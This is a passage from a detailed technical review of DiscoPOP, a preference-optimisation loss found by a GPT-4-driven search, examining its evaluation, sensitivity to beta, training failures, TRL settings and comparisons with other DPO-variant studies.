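Lu and colleagues call AlpacaEval and TL;DR held-out evaluations, meaning tests that played no part in producing the method. GPT-4 received only MT-Bench scores during the search, but the researchers used the AlpacaEval and TL;DR results to decide which of the seven losses to promote, so the tests were not entirely held out for DiscoPOP.

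The resulting bias is smaller than in the search because there were seven candidates instead of a hundred. If seven equally good losses had scores with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest score would exceed that loss's true win rate by about 1.35 points on average. The bias in DiscoPOP's scores should be smaller, since it was not the best on most measures and was chosen partly for its odd shape. The researchers could have avoided the problem by holding back one test until after they had chosen.

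Some evidence suggests that the losses differ in quality. PADLL and DiscoPOP rank near the top of the seven new losses on both tests, and PFL ranks last on nearly every measure, even though the TL;DR models were trained separately on different data. The rank correlation between raw AlpacaEval win rates against the starting model and raw TL;DR win rates against human-preferred summaries is 0.68, but with only seven losses, that could be chance. The correlation excludes DPO, which did better than most of the new losses on TL;DR.

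### Accuracy during training

DiscoPOP had the lowest accuracy on held-out preference pairs of the four losses whose training statistics Lu and colleagues plotted. They noted that such statistics were not strongly correlated with MT-Bench scores.

DPO and IPO provide another example. The Hugging Face page for *zephyr-7b-gemma-ipo*, a model trained on the same dataset with IPO's loss, lists a held-out accuracy of 80%, compared with 77% for the DPO model discussed in the previous section. However, IPO had the lower MT-Bench score in GPT-4's first message. The models scored on MT-Bench may have come from other runs, so the comparison is approximate.

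A weak link between accuracy and MT-Bench scores is plausible because accuracy is measured on answers already in the dataset, while MT-Bench grades answers that the model writes itself. A model can separate the dataset's answers well and still shift probability to worse answers that appear in no pair. DiscoPOP was the least successful of the four at the task they were all trained on, but its low accuracy does not prove that it produces a worse chat model.

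## Sentiment control and sensitivity to beta

Lu and colleagues trained their chat and summarization models with β = 0.05, the value from the search. They varied β in only one experiment, on film reviews, where DiscoPOP did well between 0.025 and 0.1 but training failed at 0.01, 2.5 and 5.

### Training GPT-2 to write positive reviews

The starting model was OpenAI's GPT-2, a small language model released in 2019, further trained on film reviews from the website IMDb. It had to write a positive continuation of a review from an opening of two to eight tokens. In each preference pair, the chosen continuation was the more positive one.

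Lu and colleagues trained models at nine values of β from 0.01 to 5, each 2 or 2.5 times the one before. Each run made three passes through the data with 64 pairs per update and took about half an hour on four GPUs. The learning rate was 5e-5, a hundred times the rate in the search.

This experiment uses an existing sentiment classifier instead of a GPT-4 judge. The classifier scores each continuation, of at most 60 tokens, and that score is the reward. Because the score measures only how positive the text is, a model could get a high reward by answering every prompt with the same very positive sentence. To detect this, the researchers also measured the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model.

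A chart shows each trained model as a point, with KL divergence on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis. The top left corner is best, since models there combine high reward with low KL divergence. Rafailov and colleagues had used the same kind of chart to test DPO.

Each point is an average over ten rounds of generation with different random seeds. Averaging reduces the random variation from sampling text, but it does not show how much the result would change if the model were trained again.

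### What the curves show

At β = 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1, the DiscoPOP models had higher rewards than the DPO models and stayed closer to the reference model. In a wider comparison that included the hinge loss, PADLL and AQFL, DiscoPOP had a slightly higher reward than the others at β = 0.05 and 0.1.

At β = 0.5 and 1, DPO and DiscoPOP both drifted further from the reference model and earned less reward. DiscoPOP generally still outperformed DPO, but by a smaller margin. The other losses showed similar trends at these values.

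The extra drift is odd, since a larger β should keep the model closer to the reference model. Part of the reason may be that each pair has only one label, so its judgments are unanimous, and β then stops limiting the drift. AdamW also cancels most of β's effect on the size of each update, so the high learning rate may have affected the drift more than β did.

Lu and colleagues present these results as charts, without a table of values or error estimates. The charts support a modest lead for DiscoPOP over DPO on this task at low β, but they can't show whether the lead would remain if the models were retrained.

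Both charts also cover only β from 0.025 to 1, where training converged. DiscoPOP failed to converge at the other three values, and the paper gives no results for the other losses there.

### Generated and corrected forms

GPT-4's code for DiscoPOP multiplies ρ by β in the two losses but not in the blending weight, σ(ρ). Changing β therefore stretches or squeezes the two losses but doesn't change the width of the transition between them, so each β gives a loss with a different shape.

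The code for DBAQL, AQL, AQFL and PFL had similar faults, and PFL's code did not use β at all. Lu and colleagues warned that a change in the loss's shape could prevent convergence or make a model collapse. They therefore used rewritten losses for the IMDb runs, including the corrected form of DiscoPOP, whose weight is σ(βρ/τ). They suggested that future searches require the code to multiply ρ by β before using it in any other way.

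The two forms belong to one family. The corrected form keeps τ at 0.05, and the generated form is what the same formula gives when τ equals β. The slope at zero from the section on the non-convex stretch, (1 − log 2)/(4τ) − 3/4 per unit of βρ, therefore covers both. Multiplying it by β gives the slope per unit of ρ:

generated form: (1 − log 2)/4 − 3β/4 = 0.077 − 0.75β

corrected form: β · [(1 − log 2)/0.2 − 3/4] = 0.784β

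The generated form's slope at zero becomes negative when β rises above about 0.102, so the first gradient then points in the right direction. The corrected form's slope at zero is positive at every β. DPO's is −0.5β, so the corrected form's first gradient is always 1.57 times as large as DPO's and points in the opposite direction.

The width of the hump also changes with β. The corrected form depends only on βρ, so its rising stretch always runs from βρ = −0.119 to βρ = 0.072, and its width in ρ is proportional to 1/β. The table gives calculated values for both forms.

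| β | Generated form: slope at zero as a multiple of DPO's | Generated form: rising stretch in ρ | Corrected form: rising stretch in ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −13.8 | −4.1 to 3.4 | −11.9 to 7.2 |
| 0.025 | −4.6 | −3.2 to 2.3 | −4.7 to 2.9 |
| 0.05 | −1.57 | −2.4 to 1.4 | −2.4 to 1.4 |
| 0.1 | −0.03 | −1.2 to 0.1 | −1.2 to 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.89 | none | −0.47 to 0.29 |
| 1 | 1.35 | none | −0.12 to 0.07 |
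| 5 | 1.47 | none | −0.024 to 0.014 |

Lu and colleagues write that DiscoPOP takes the form of DPO's loss when β is high. The two do look alike when the corrected form is plotted against ρ, because the hump becomes too narrow to see, but every pair still starts inside the hump.

The generated form has a different problem at high β. When ρ is very negative, the weight on the exponential loss shrinks like exp(ρ) while the loss itself grows like exp(−βρ), so their product scales like exp((1 − β)ρ). This approaches zero if β is below 1 but grows without bound if β is above 1. At β = 2.5 and ρ = −10, the generated form's slope is about −4.9 million, compared with −2.5 for DPO. In the corrected form, the weight shrinks like exp(20βρ), which is faster than the exponential loss grows at any β.

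### Stuck on negative reviews at β = 0.01

At β = 0.01, the DiscoPOP model wrote mostly negative reviews and received a reward of about 0.15. Lu and colleagues suspect that training got stuck in the local minimum to the left of zero.

The position of that minimum fits the observed results. At β = 0.05, it is so close to zero that a model stuck there would behave much like the starting model. At β = 0.01, it is at ρ = −11.9, where the probability of the chosen continuation relative to the rejected one has fallen by a factor of about 140,000. Since the rejected continuations are the less positive ones, a model that settled there would strongly favour negative reviews.

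The minimum is also harder to leave, because the pairs' values of ρ must spread out further before training gets past the hump. The earlier calculation for normally distributed values gives a required standard deviation of about 15 at β = 0.01, compared with about 3 at β = 0.05.

Such a spread is harder to reach with short texts, because ρ sums the changes over all the tokens in an answer. If the training reviews were about 60 tokens long, like the ones the models wrote, each token's log-probability would have to change by 0.3 on average to cross the 19 units between the minimum and the maximum. In the earlier example of a 400-token chat answer at β = 0.05, a change of 0.01 per token was enough.

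The uniformity of the task may have added to the difficulty. In every IMDb pair, the preferred change is from negative to positive sentiment, so an update that lowers ρ for one pair probably lowers it for most of the others, and the whole set can move towards the minimum together. Preferences in chat data depend on many different qualities, so the values of ρ should spread out sooner.

Without the correction, the model would probably still have got stuck at β = 0.01. The generated form has a narrower rising stretch there, about 7 units compared with 19 in the corrected form, but its hump is much steeper. By the same calculation, it would need a standard deviation of about 17, slightly more than the corrected form. Because its minimum is at ρ = −4.1, the stuck model would have leaned less strongly towards negative reviews.

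Lu and colleagues also offer a more general explanation, that β stayed at 0.05 throughout the search. This explains why the search could not reveal the problem, but the failure itself more likely comes from the width of the hump relative to how far training moves ρ.

Raising τ above about 0.11, where the hump disappears, could make low values of β usable, but it would also weaken DiscoPOP's emphasis on correctly ranked pairs. The IMDb experiment kept τ at 0.05, so it can't show whether the trade-off would be worthwhile.

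### Collapse at β = 2.5 and 5

In the failed runs at high β, the loss instead spiked sharply and then dropped to 0, and the model's outputs became NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer returns for an undefined calculation. Lu and colleagues suggest that the non-convex stretch produced a large gradient, which gradient clipping could have prevented. Clipping shrinks any gradient above a set size before the optimizer uses it.

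The formula gives this explanation only limited support. On the rising stretch, the slope of the corrected form peaks at 0.82β. DPO's slope approaches β in magnitude on badly misranked pairs, so the hump is no steeper than DPO's loss gets at the same β. The corrected form differs in how abruptly its slope changes sign. At β = 5 the rising stretch is only 0.04 units of ρ wide, so a tiny change in the model can reverse a pair's gradient.

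Another possible cause is numerical overflow. The largest number that the standard 32-bit format can hold is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, or exp(88.7), so exp(−βρ) overflows to infinity once βρ falls below about −88.7. The weight on the exponential loss, σ(βρ/τ), is then so small that it rounds to zero. The exact product of the two would be practically zero, but zero times infinity gives NaN. A single such preference pair makes the gradient NaN, and the next update spreads NaN to the model's weights.

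The threshold in ρ depends on β:

| β | Value of ρ below which exp(−βρ) overflows |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | −1,774 |
| 1 | −89 |
| 2.5 | −35 |
| 5 | −18 |

This would explain why training survived at β = 1 but not at 2.5 or 5. It would also fit the spike in the loss, since a pair near the threshold has a logistic loss of about 89, compared with a starting loss of 0.85. The final loss of 0 may come from the logging. The trainer in TRL, Hugging Face's library for post-training language models, filters NaN and infinite losses out of its logs by default. If the researchers' version did the same, a run with only NaN losses could have shown a loss of 0.

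This explanation is untested, and it does not explain how the collapse began. At β = 2.5, DPO matches an 80% preference at a ρ of only 0.55, so training has already gone badly wrong by the time a pair reaches ρ = −35. The high learning rate may have caused this, perhaps together with the reversed first gradients. Training with DPO might have recovered from the same spike because the logistic loss stays finite.

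Gradient clipping would not repair a NaN, because it scales all the gradients by their combined norm, which is NaN if any gradient is. TRL now clips gradients by default, so if the version that Lu and colleagues used did too, their runs already included the remedy they propose.

A small change to the code would test the overflow explanation. The program can add log σ(βρ/τ) to −βρ and exponentiate the sum, instead of multiplying σ(βρ/τ) by exp(−βρ). The result is mathematically the same, but the sum never becomes large enough for its exponential to overflow. If the runs at β = 2.5 and 5 still ended in NaN, something other than this overflow would have to be the cause.

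The generated form would explain these failures without overflow, because its exponential term grows without bound only when β is above 1, but Lu and colleagues say they used the corrected code for the IMDb experiment.

### Reproducing the settings in TRL

TRL's DPO trainer includes DiscoPOP as a loss option. The August 2026 documentation lists a separate setting for τ, which GPT-4's code does not have, so TRL most likely uses the corrected form.

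Selecting the loss does not reproduce the settings used in the paper's search. The trainer's default β is 0.1, twice the value in the search, and several other defaults also differ. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a page of recommended settings for published methods, lists settings that match the search more closely. The table compares these settings with those of the search. Where the index gives no value, the trainer's default applies.

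| Setting | Search | TRL default | TRL's recipe for DiscoPOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| τ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Learning rate | 5e-7 | 1e-6 | 5e-7 |
| Pairs per GPU at a time | 2 | 8 | 64 |
| Rounds per update | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Passes through the data | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Cosine | Linear | Linear |
| Warm-up | First tenth of training | None | None |

The search used 128 pairs per update, spread over eight GPUs. The recipe's batch size of 64 is a per-GPU setting in TRL, so it gives 128 pairs per update on two GPUs but 512 on eight. To match the search, the recipe also needs two passes over the data, a cosine learning-rate schedule and a warm-up.

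The default β of 0.1 may be a reasonable choice, since DiscoPOP did well at that value on IMDb. However, the rising stretch of the loss, measured in ρ, is half as wide as in the search, and the model stays closer to the reference model, as it would under DPO. Without a warm-up, training also uses the full learning rate for the first updates, which are the ones DiscoPOP's hump can send in the wrong direction.

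A low β calls for more caution. The index gives β = 0.01 for WPO, which weights the pairs in the DPO loss, and for RPO, which adds a term that trains the model to reproduce the chosen answers. Both use DPO's logistic loss. Anyone who replaced it with DiscoPOP without changing β would be using the value at which the IMDb model learned to write negative reviews. Longer answers and more varied data might help training escape the minimum, but it would be sensible to check whether the average ρ falls below zero and stays there during the first few hundred updates.

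### DPO's own sensitivity to its settings

DPO is also sensitive to β. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*, studied how preference losses behave away from their best settings. They objected to the common practice of carefully tuning a new method and comparing it with a baseline at fixed default settings. A user who can do only a few training runs needs to know how well a method works at a typical setting, which the best result from a large search does not show.

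The researchers compared DPO with two alternatives. SimPO drops the reference model, uses each answer's average log-probability per token, and requires the chosen answer to lead by a set margin. LN-DPO, their own variant, keeps the reference model but divides each answer's log-ratio by its length.

Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium model was trained on one set of preference pairs about safety and helpfulness and tested on prompts from another. A separate reward model scored the answers. Each method was run with many combinations of learning rate, number of training passes and its own settings, including five values of β between 0.01 and 0.5 for DPO. The experiments took roughly 86,000 GPU hours.

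DPO, LN-DPO and SimPO performed similarly at their best settings. LN-DPO's average score was 0.3% higher than DPO's, and SimPO's was 2.7% higher than DPO's. In direct comparisons, DPO's answers beat SimPO's 47.5% of the time. When Ahrabian and colleagues compared each method's 75th-percentile run, DPO's win rate fell to 44.3%, so its performance dropped more than SimPO's away from the best settings. Many of the DPO runs failed to improve on the starting model.

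DPO scored higher at lower values of β, but its scores also varied more from run to run. Ahrabian and colleagues judged that β = 0.05 best balanced performance and stability. Lu and colleagues used the same value in their search, so a badly chosen β is less likely to have weakened their DPO baseline. The match is only suggestive, because the best β can change with the model, the data and the learning rate.

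DiscoPOP fails at β values of 2.5 and 5, but these are far above anything that Ahrabian and colleagues tried for DPO, so few users are likely to need them. Its failure at 0.01 is more serious because that value falls within the range they searched, at the end where DPO can score highest but is least stable.

They did not test DiscoPOP, and the IMDb sweep is only a partial substitute because it varied β but kept the learning rate and the number of passes fixed. A fuller comparison would train several models with DPO and several with DiscoPOP at each combination of β and learning rate, and report the failed runs along with the successful ones. That would show whether DiscoPOP's lead at low β comes with a higher risk of a failed run.

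## Independent tests and later use

No one other than Lu and colleagues appears to have published results for a model trained with DiscoPOP, whether for text, images, speech or code. Later papers cite the loss and at least two public code libraries implement it, but no known independent result confirms or refutes its small lead over DPO.

Computing time is unlikely to explain the gap, since five runs of DiscoPOP and five of DPO would take about five hours in the original setup. The number of competing methods is a likelier reason. Sun, for example, mentions a large body of DPO variants but compares a new method with only three baselines.

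The closest substitute for an independent test of DiscoPOP is work that compares other preference losses after tuning each one. The studies below didn't include DiscoPOP, so they can't settle how it performs against other losses, but they show how often a small advantage of one loss over another remains after tuning.

### Six convex losses on one task

In 2024, Tang and colleagues compared six losses of the form f(βρ) on a summarization task: the logistic and exponential losses that DiscoPOP combines, and the squared, hinge, truncated squared and Savage losses. They used a preference model with 11 billion parameters in place of human judgment. For each loss, they trained models for 20,000 steps at many values of β and two learning rates, testing each model every 2,000 steps.

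With all six losses, a model's win rate rose as it moved away from its starting point, then fell because it had begun to over-optimise for the training preferences. The peaks were about equally high and came at about the same KL divergence. The exponential loss seemed slightly better than the rest, but the researchers doubted that the difference was statistically significant.

The squared and truncated squared losses performed best at a β of about 1, and the other four at about 10. In a second experiment, a PaLM 2 model compared 2,000 summaries from each trained model with the starting model's. The best β was then between 0.1 and 1 for every loss. The losses again performed about equally well, and the choice of β mattered more than the choice of loss.

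The search that produced DiscoPOP held β at 0.05 for every loss, but the same β has different effects in DiscoPOP and DPO. In the earlier calculation for judges who disagree, if 80% of judges prefer one answer, DiscoPOP at β = 0.05 settles at ρ = 31, where DPO would settle at β = 0.044. If only 60% prefer it, DPO would need a β of 0.026 to match DiscoPOP. DiscoPOP therefore behaves somewhat like DPO with a lower β, and in the experiments by Ahrabian and colleagues, DPO tended to score higher at lower β. Part of DiscoPOP's lead on the chat tests could come from this, and Lu and colleagues ran no chat test of DPO at a lower β that would rule it out.

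The six losses lack two of DiscoPOP's unusual features. All of them slope downwards at ρ = 0, as Tang and colleagues require, so their experiments do not test the hump. None of them switches from one curve to another either.

There are also theoretical reasons to think the choice of loss matters. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) derives a family of losses from a convex function h. All of these losses have the same ideal solution, which reproduces the preference rates in the data. But real training stops short of that solution, and h determines how strongly each preference pair affects the model, so different losses in the family can still produce different models.

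The argument applies only partly to DiscoPOP. DiscoPOP weights pairs differently from DPO, but it lies outside this family because its ideal solution also differs, turning an 80% preference into 83%. Any advantage from its weighting would come with that distortion.

### Eight methods under one tuning protocol

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) is a larger and more recent comparison. It tested eight methods with the same starting models and data, using at least six values of β and four learning rates for each.

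Four of the methods (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) are pairwise, meaning their loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. ORPO scores an answer by its odds, which is its probability divided by one minus that probability. The other four (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT) are pointwise, meaning they push the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down separately.

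The table gives results for two of the setups. In one, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model summarised 500 Reddit posts from TL;DR, and GPT-4o compared its summaries with those in the dataset. In the other, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on UltraFeedback, a broad set of preference pairs, and tested on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark scored by an AI judge.

| Method | Type | TL;DR win rate, 3B | ArenaHard win rate, 8B |
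|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 35.6% | 2.6% |
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2% | 19.0% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6% | 21.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2% | 20.9% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6% | 17.3% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8% | 15.1% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4% | 15.2% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2% | 13.5% |

On TL;DR, seven of the eight methods are within 2.4 points of one another. With 500 posts, the standard error of the difference between two methods is about 1.8 points, which is too large to rank these seven. Lu and colleagues also found almost no difference between DPO and DiscoPOP on TL;DR, as one would expect on such an easy task.

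On ArenaHard, the pairwise methods averaged 20.1% and the pointwise methods 15.3%. Gorbatovski and colleagues checked all 70 ways of dividing the eight methods into two groups of four, and a random division would produce a gap this large only once in 70. The pairwise methods also scored higher with Mistral 7B, a model from another family. Results were mixed with the 3-billion-parameter Llama on UltraFeedback.

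Their explanation is that each prompt has its own bias, an average score shared by all its answers. Training with a pointwise loss goes partly toward changing that average, while a pairwise loss is unaffected by it, so training can go toward the ranking. They expect the difference to show only on tasks of medium difficulty, because the model has enough capacity to learn both the average and the ranking on easy tasks and too little to learn either on very hard ones.

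Like DPO, DiscoPOP depends only on ρ, so it belongs with the pairwise methods, which did better here. The differences within that group are small. SimPO leads DPO by 2.5 points, but their confidence intervals, each about ±2 points, overlap.

The most relevant comparison for DiscoPOP is between DPO and IPO, which differ mainly in the function applied to ρ. These functions have very different shapes, yet after tuning, the methods were only 0.2 points apart on TL;DR and 0.1 on ArenaHard. Apart from its hump, DiscoPOP's function is much closer in shape to DPO's than IPO's is.

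Tuning had larger effects. ORPO and ASFT originally had no β, which amounts to fixing it at 1. When Gorbatovski and colleagues added β and tuned it, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose by 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT in the 8-billion-parameter setup. DiscoPOP led DPO by 2.0 points on the corresponding measure, with neither loss tuned. ORPO and ASFT probably gained more than DPO would, because a β of 1 was a poor starting point, but their gains show that an untuned setting can easily hide an improvement the size of DiscoPOP's lead, or make one appear where there is none.

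### A new baseline in 2026

By 2026, DPO was no longer the only baseline for new methods. Sun wrote in June that several DPO variants had not consistently outperformed SimPO and were often more sensitive to tuning. The paper does not name these variants or give their scores, so this is not a test of DiscoPOP. The paper's published comparison covers DPO, SimPO and AlphaDPO, which adjusts SimPO's margin for each pair.

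| Method | Llama 3 8B, length-controlled | Llama 3 8B, raw | Gemma 2 9B, length-controlled | Gemma 2 9B, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.8% | 39.5% | 66.9% | 70.4% |
| SimPO | 44.0% | 37.7% | 73.1% | 66.1% |
| AlphaDPO | 41.5% | 33.1% | 74.9% | 65.3% |

These AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates have no error estimates, and the ranking depends on the measure and the starting model. SimPO beats DPO on both models when length is controlled, but DPO beats both alternatives on both models without that control. AlphaDPO beats SimPO on one model and loses to it on the other.

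Settings affect these results too. The five best configurations of Sun's method on Llama 3 have length-controlled win rates between 43.5% and 46.4%, a wider range than the gap between DPO and SimPO on that model. A test of DiscoPOP today would need both DPO and SimPO as baselines, with similar tuning effort for all three.

### Evolving objectives on a simulated robot

In *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*, Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024) also automated the discovery of preference objectives, but they searched on a simulated robot, where the true reward is known, because they considered testing on language models expensive and noisy. They then tried the resulting objectives on language models. The work is not fully independent of the DiscoPOP team, since Jakob Foerster is an author of both papers and Chris Lu, also of the DiscoPOP team, had written an earlier paper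 with Alfano and Sapora.

The robot is a four-legged "ant" in the physics simulator MuJoCo. It can already walk and must learn to do so without using one leg. An agent trained directly on this task earns a reward of about 3,900, and the original walker earns 1,700. The preference data consist of 1,280 pairs of recorded walks, each 1,000 steps long, labelled by a simulated Bradley-Terry judge. To imitate the faults of real data, the researchers also made datasets with 10% or 30% of the labels reversed, and one of mixed quality, where both walks in a pair could come from the same agent.

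Lu and colleagues let GPT-4 write any loss in code, and nearly all of the results were functions of ρ. Alfano and colleagues fixed the structure and let a numerical search choose the functions within it. The two-step version, which follows a stage of imitation training as DPO does, maximises the average of

g(β · [m(π(chosen)) − m(π_ref(chosen)) − m(π(rejected)) + m(π_ref(rejected))])

If m is the logarithm, the bracket is ρ, and if g is also log σ, the objective is DPO's. Changing m is equivalent to replacing the KL divergence in the original penalty with another measure of distance. Changing g corresponds to changing the loss function f, as GPT-4 did. The one-step version drops the reference model and adds a term that rewards imitating the chosen walk.

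Small neural networks represent the functions m and g. The networks have no negative weights and are built from increasing functions, so m and g always increase. The search space therefore excludes any loss with a hump, including DiscoPOP.

The search used evolution strategies, a method that improves parameters without differentiating through the training process. If ζ stands for the networks' parameters and F(ζ) for the reward of an agent trained with them, the direction of improvement is approximately the average of

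ε · [F(ζ + sε) − F(ζ − sε)] / (2s)

over random perturbations ε, where s sets their size. Each update used 128 perturbations in both directions. It therefore required 256 trained agents, each scored on 100 walks. One update thus involved more training runs than the entire search for DiscoPOP, which is feasible only because the agents are so much smaller than language models.

The table gives average rewards with standard errors over 25 agents. "Best existing" is the best of nine known methods, each tuned for each dataset, and "learned" refers to objectives found by the search.

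| Objective | Base data | Mixed quality | 10% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3,528 ± 58 | 2,766 ± 89 | 3,082 ± 80 | 1,519 ± 140 |
| Best existing | 3,683 ± 78 | 3,117 ± 185 | 3,162 ± 66 | 2,049 ± 33 |
| Two-step, learned m | 3,595 ± 58 | 2,785 ± 78 | 3,197 ± 58 | 1,687 ± 58 |
| Two-step, learned m and g | 3,736 ± 51 | 3,202 ± 64 | 3,488 ± 73 | 2,253 ± 125 |
| One-step, all functions learned | 3,931 ± 69 | 3,244 ± 55 | 3,834 ± 82 | 3,417 ± 82 |

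The search produced the one-step objective on the data with 30% of labels reversed and both two-step objectives on the mixed-quality data. The settings for all three stayed the same on the other datasets.

With g fixed at log σ, the two-step search rediscovered DPO. When the search could also change g, it found an objective that beat DPO on all four datasets, by 2.7 to 4 standard errors. This supports DiscoPOP's premise that the function applied to ρ is worth searching over. However, the evidence comes only from this robot, and the search also used the robot's true reward.

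Most hand-designed losses have their largest gradients on pairs in the wrong order. One of the best objectives, the one-step objective from the data with 30% of labels reversed, instead applies only the imitation term when the chosen walk is less probable than the rejected one. Its preference gradient grows as the chosen walk becomes relatively more probable. Compared with DPO, DiscoPOP also shifts emphasis toward correctly ordered pairs, but far less, and its gradient still shrinks as ρ grows.

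### From the robot to language models

The learned objectives did not transfer well to language models. Those with a fixed g were versions of known methods and performed like them. The objectives with a learned g had been the best on the robot, but Alfano and colleagues wrote that they "performed poorly" on language models.

Two reasons have been suggested. The robot's dataset covers most of the situations the robot can get into, while preference pairs cover a tiny share of possible texts, so an objective that keeps optimising pairs already ranked correctly is more likely to over-optimise a language model. The search also exposed the learned functions to only a narrow range of inputs, and they behaved irregularly outside it. DiscoPOP avoids both problems to some extent, because GPT-4's candidate losses were used to train a language model from the start and consisted of familiar formulas.

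Alfano and colleagues then used what they had learned from the robot experiments to design an objective, TA-MPO, by hand. It begins with imitation of the chosen answers and gradually shifts to SimPO's loss. They trained Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B and compared the models' answers with GPT-4's on AlpacaEval, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. The table gives raw win rates, with length-controlled win rates in parentheses. The TA-MPO results are for the version with the best schedule.

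| Method | Gemma, DPO Mix 7K | Gemma, Capybara 7K | Mistral, DPO Mix 7K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 30.7% (31.0%) | 37.9% (32.8%) | 32.8% (29.5%) |
| SimPO | 32.5% (25.8%) | 27.3% (23.6%) | 28.1% (22.6%) |
| TA-MPO | 35.4% (29.1%) | 39.4% (33.8%) | 41.6% (30.6%) |

TA-MPO has the highest raw win rate in every column. When length is controlled, its lead over DPO shrinks to about 1 point on two datasets, and it trails by 1.9 points on the third. Longer answers probably account for much of the raw lead. The training recipes also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the losses. TA-MPO had four passes through the data at a learning rate of 5e-5, while DPO had three passes of imitation at that rate and one pass of preference training at a hundredth of it.

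Alfano and colleagues did not include DiscoPOP among their baselines, but they discuss it and call the two approaches complementary, since one could combine DiscoPOP's loss with a learned m. Two of their three language-model experiments used the dataset from the original search, and all three used the same β of 0.05, so adding DiscoPOP would have come close to re-running the original experiment.

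The robot task would be an even better place to test the idea that DiscoPOP's hump filters out wrong labels. It is practical to train 25 agents on it, which is enough to average out the luck of a single run. Because the researchers reverse labels themselves, they could also check directly whether the reversed pairs collect near DiscoPOP's local minimum more often than the others.

### DiscoPOP in TRL

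The loss lacks independent tests, but it is easy to use. As of August 2026, Hugging Face's TRL still offers it as one of 15 named losses in the DPO trainer, where DPO's logistic loss remains the default. Users can also combine several losses with weights they set, for example to add a term that rewards imitating the preferred answers.

This list shows which losses are available, but not whether people use them. Hugging Face's index of papers links some of the other losses to well-known models or training recipes. It links length-normalised DPO to Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe for training chat models, and a mixture of three losses to the vision-language model InternVL2-8B-MPO. Its entry for DiscoPOP refers only to the original paper.

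Hugging Face overstates DiscoPOP's results in its trainer documentation when it says the loss "outperformed other optimization losses" on IMDb reviews, TL;DR summaries and AlpacaEval 2.0. DPO beat DiscoPOP on three of the four TL;DR measures, and PADLL beat it on three of the four AlpacaEval measures. The IMDb result supports the claim better, but only for the values of β at which training succeeded.

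The index's recipe for reproducing DiscoPOP also has a discrepancy. It cites the paper's appendix for a batch size of 64 per GPU, but the appendix gives 2 for the chat models. The 64 may come from the IMDb experiment, which used 64 pairs per update in total. It may also be a copying error, because the recipe for another method, APO, has the same line and comment.

Anyone attempting the missing re-run on eight GPUs with the larger batches would get only about 40 updates, compared with a little over 100 in the search. With far fewer steps to get past the hump, a poor score would not be fair evidence against the original result.
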